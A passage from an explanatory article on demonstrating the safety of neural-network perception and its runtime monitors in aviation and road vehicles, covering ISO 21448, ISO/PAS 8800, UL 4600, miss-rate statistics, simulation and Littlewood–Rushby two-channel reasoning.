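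Earlier work by Fateh Kaakai, one of the committee's two chairs, suggests one possible approach. Kaakai and colleagues sort the data a network can encounter in operation into categories, then use these to decide what the network must handle and what the surrounding system must. Under such a scheme, a monitor would cover particular categories, such as values outside the ODD, and would not count as a general safeguard.

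### Evidence for road vehicles

Kaakai and colleagues define the operational design domain (ODD) starting from the parameters of the data, whereas developers of road vehicles usually define it through scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars at dusk. The main road standards also focus on dangerous situations and on the argument that a manufacturer builds around them.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, which includes most perception failures. The manufacturer chooses an acceptance criterion, for example that the car causes no more crashes than human drivers do. It turns this into a validation target, such as a distance to drive without a dangerous event, like RAND's 275 million miles. The manufacturer then has to show that it has dealt with the known dangerous scenarios and that unknown ones are rare enough. It can add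 a monitor that restricts the system in fog, but must then reassess the remaining risk. The standard also addresses foreseeable misuse, so the maker of a driver-assistance system has to consider inattentive drivers.

ISO/PAS 8800, which followed in December 2024, applies specifically to AI in road vehicles. It calls for an assurance argument that connects the safety requirements for a learned component to evidence, including evidence about its datasets. For example, if the component must detect pedestrians at night, developers should be able to trace this requirement to night-time images in the training and test data. Monitors are among the design measures that can support the argument.

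UL 4600, the standard behind part of the freight-train argument, requires an independently assessed safety case for the complete autonomous product. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show during operation that a claim in the safety case is wrong. If a company claims that its monitor misses at most 1% of failures, engineers could keep testing this claim by regularly searching random recordings for failures that raised no alarm. They would find only failures they can recognise afterwards, but they wouldn't have to wait for a crash or a complaint.

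None of these three standards sets a maximum miss rate. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and need not follow any of the three. Aviation has fixed numerical targets, so it is possible to calculate what would have to be proved about a monitor there.

### Three billion landings

Suppose a network that guides landings fails once in 1,000 landings, and an unflagged failure could destroy the aircraft. If the target for Catastrophic failures is treated as a limit per landing, it allows one unflagged failure in a billion landings, so the monitor may miss at most one failure in a million. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 million independent recorded failures with no misses. Recording that many failures would take about 3 billion landings.

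Testing the whole system directly would take just as long, since 3 divided by one in a billion is also 3 billion. The two approaches take equally long whatever the network's failure rate. If the network fails with probability p and the target is T, the monitor's miss rate must be at most T/p. Showing this takes 3p/T failures, and collecting that many takes (3p/T)/p = 3/T landings, so p cancels out. If the network fails a hundredth as often, the monitor's miss rate can be a hundred times higher, but each failure takes a hundred times as many landings to collect.

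The table uses the same network with less demanding targets.

| Severity of an unflagged failure | Highest miss rate | Failures to record, none missed | Landings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100 | 300 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a million | 3 million | 3 billion |

Airlines worldwide make somewhat under 40 million flights a year, so collecting the data in the last row would take all of them more than 75 years. One miss among the recorded failures would raise the requirement from 3 million failures to about 4.7 million. The monitor may still make landings much safer, but the calculation shows that it does not make safety easier to demonstrate by recording ordinary operation.

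Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot show that software fails as rarely as once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, that would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running continuously.

They also rejected combining several less reliable programs. Two programs that each fail once in about 30,000 hours would together roughly meet the target if they failed independently, but measuring how often they fail together takes as long as testing a single program to the target. The same obstacle made the freight train's six camera channels hard to verify.

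Aviation approved highly critical software by judging how engineers developed it instead of measuring its failure rate. That software has a good record, but the usual appeal to this precedent is weaker for a trained network, because reviewers cannot trace the millions of numbers inside it to requirements as they can lines of conventional code. EASA also asks for empirical failure probabilities, which require the measurements that the traditional approach avoided.

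A second reply is to start with less critical tasks. A large airline could record enough landings to meet the first row of the table, and a network that only advises an attentive pilot may not have to meet the last row. Experience in service can then support more demanding uses. This is a reasonable way to introduce the technology, but each row requires a hundred times as many landings as the one above it. A change to the network may also make earlier landings less relevant, because they were made with the previous version.

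### What simulated failures leave to prove

The cancellation assumes that failures come from ordinary landings. Engineers could instead produce them in a simulator by choosing low sun, dirty lenses and unusual runways. If the network failed in one simulated landing out of ten, 30 million landings would yield the required 3 million failures. At one minute per landing, 1,000 computers would need about three weeks to run them.

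This means engineers don't have to wait for failures, but they still have to estimate how often the network fails in reality. They can easily check a rate near one in 1,000 with tens of thousands of real landings. They also need evidence that the monitor would do as well on real failures as on simulated ones, which is much harder to get.

Suppose the monitor has flagged all 3 million simulated failures and all 300 real failures from 300,000 landings. The real failures alone support a claim that the monitor misses at most 1% of failures. The claim that it misses at most one in a million is 10,000 times stronger, and the additional strength depends entirely on how closely the simulated failures resemble real ones.

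A rare kind of failure that the simulator cannot produce could make the claim false. If it accounts for one in 1,000 real failures and the monitor always misses it, the miss rate is at least 1,000 times the permitted value. There is still a 74% chance that none of the 300 real failures is of this kind. Simulating more landings would not help, because none of them would contain it.

The developers would have to show that missing kinds account for less than one real failure in a million. This share is again a missing mass, measured over failures instead of trips, and estimating it from recordings alone would take millions of real failures. Engineers might do better with a physical argument, listing the ways light travels from a runway through air and lens to the sensor and checking how accurately the simulator reproduces each. This can make a good simulator credible, but it is hard to see how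 it could support a figure as precise as one in a million.

The mix of causes among the simulated failures also needs to be realistic. If low sun causes a larger share of them than it does in real operation, the engineers have to reweight the results, as they would for recorded failures from a different mix of conditions.

### Benchmark scores and verified rules

Developers often cite a monitor's score on a public benchmark as evidence for it. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* that optimising detectors for such measures is not enough to support safety claims. They want developers to design and verify a detector for the intended function and its operating conditions.

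The number of images alone supports their view. The usual test set of house numbers has 26,032 images. Rejecting all of them would show only that a monitor's miss rate is at most about 1 in 8,700, and only for house numbers. Guérin and colleagues' experiments also show that a monitor that scores high at recognising unfamiliar images does not necessarily catch errors.

Benchmarks are still useful for rejecting monitors. A monitor that misses a tenth of the failures in a standard test is unlikely to miss only one in a million in flight. But a good score applies only to the benchmark's mix of images, so a safety case needs a separate reason to believe that the mix in operation is similar.

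A monitor can also apply rules to flight data. A program that checks whether the aircraft is inside the landing cone contains only a handful of comparisons, so engineers can verify it completely by conventional methods, and its sensors have known failure rates. If aircraft leave the cone on one approach in 1,000, and the monitor fails to detect one such case in a million, the network operates outside the cone undetected about once in a billion approaches. Engineers could support such a figure with established data on navigation equipment, without recording any of the network's errors.

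The weakness is that the verified rule checks the aircraft's position and not the network's answer, which can be dangerous when wrong. In the runway experiment, the ODD monitor applied its rules without error but missed 77% of the network's errors. In Kläs and colleagues' formula for the stop-sign network, such a monitor mainly reduces q, the share of use outside the intended conditions, so the failure rate within those conditions still requires separate evidence.

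Well-chosen limits can lower that rate too, as they did in the air taxi tests. But a simple rule cannot enforce a limit on a condition that the aircraft does not measure, such as haze over the far end of the runway. A verified rule therefore deserves credit for keeping the system within the conditions its data covers, as far as the aircraft can measure them, but little credit for detecting errors within those conditions.

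### A monitor that may be perfect

In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012), Bev Littlewood and John Rushby show how to credit a second channel without counting its failures. They pair a complex channel, which surely has faults, with one so simple that it may have none. The simple channel is perfect if it will never fail in operation. Engineers cannot be sure that it is perfect, but they can express their doubt as a probability.

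If the complex channel fails on a fraction P_A of demands, and the simple one is imperfect with probability P_B, then

probability that both fail on a random demand ≤ P_A × P_B

The two probabilities can be multiplied even if the same situations are difficult for both channels, because whether the monitor is perfect was settled when engineers built it and does not depend on which landing comes next. The formula also assumes the worst about an imperfect monitor, that it fails whenever the network does. If the network fails once in 1,000 landings and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given landing is at most one in a million. The evidence for the monitor's figure can come from mathematical proof and inspection instead of millions of recorded failures.

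Doubts about the two channels may be connected, for example if both teams worked from the same mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a third number, C, for the probability of a shared flaw that defeats both:

probability of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

If C is one in 100,000, the limit in the example rises from one in a million to about 11 in a million, and improving either channel hardly lowers it. To reach one in a billion, engineers would have to be almost certain that the requirements were right. An ODD that leaves out a relevant condition is a plausible example of a flaw in the requirements, because it can mislead both the people who train the network and the people who set the monitor's limits.

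The argument applies poorly to most monitors of learned perception. The ODD monitor for the runway camera certainly misses errors, so its probability of being imperfect is 1 and the limit is the network's own failure rate. The check on the runway's shape is also imperfect, however carefully engineers verify its code, because it cannot detect four corners that have all shifted together. Monitors that learn what is normal from images have no short specification against which anyone could prove them perfect.

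A simple channel is more promising if it checks the consequence of an error instead of the image. A program could use satellite navigation to check whether the aircraft is within a safe corridor to the runway, and order it to climb away if it leaves. A wrong runway position would then matter only while the aircraft stayed inside the corridor. Engineers could plausibly prove such a program correct, but they would have to account separately for faults in the navigation signal and the risk of unnecessary climbs. Littlewood and Rushby include the risk from needless interventions when they apply their method to aircraft monitors.

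This works only while the satellite signal is available. There is no comparable corridor for the camera used to detect other aircraft, because the safe path depends on where the undetected aircraft is.
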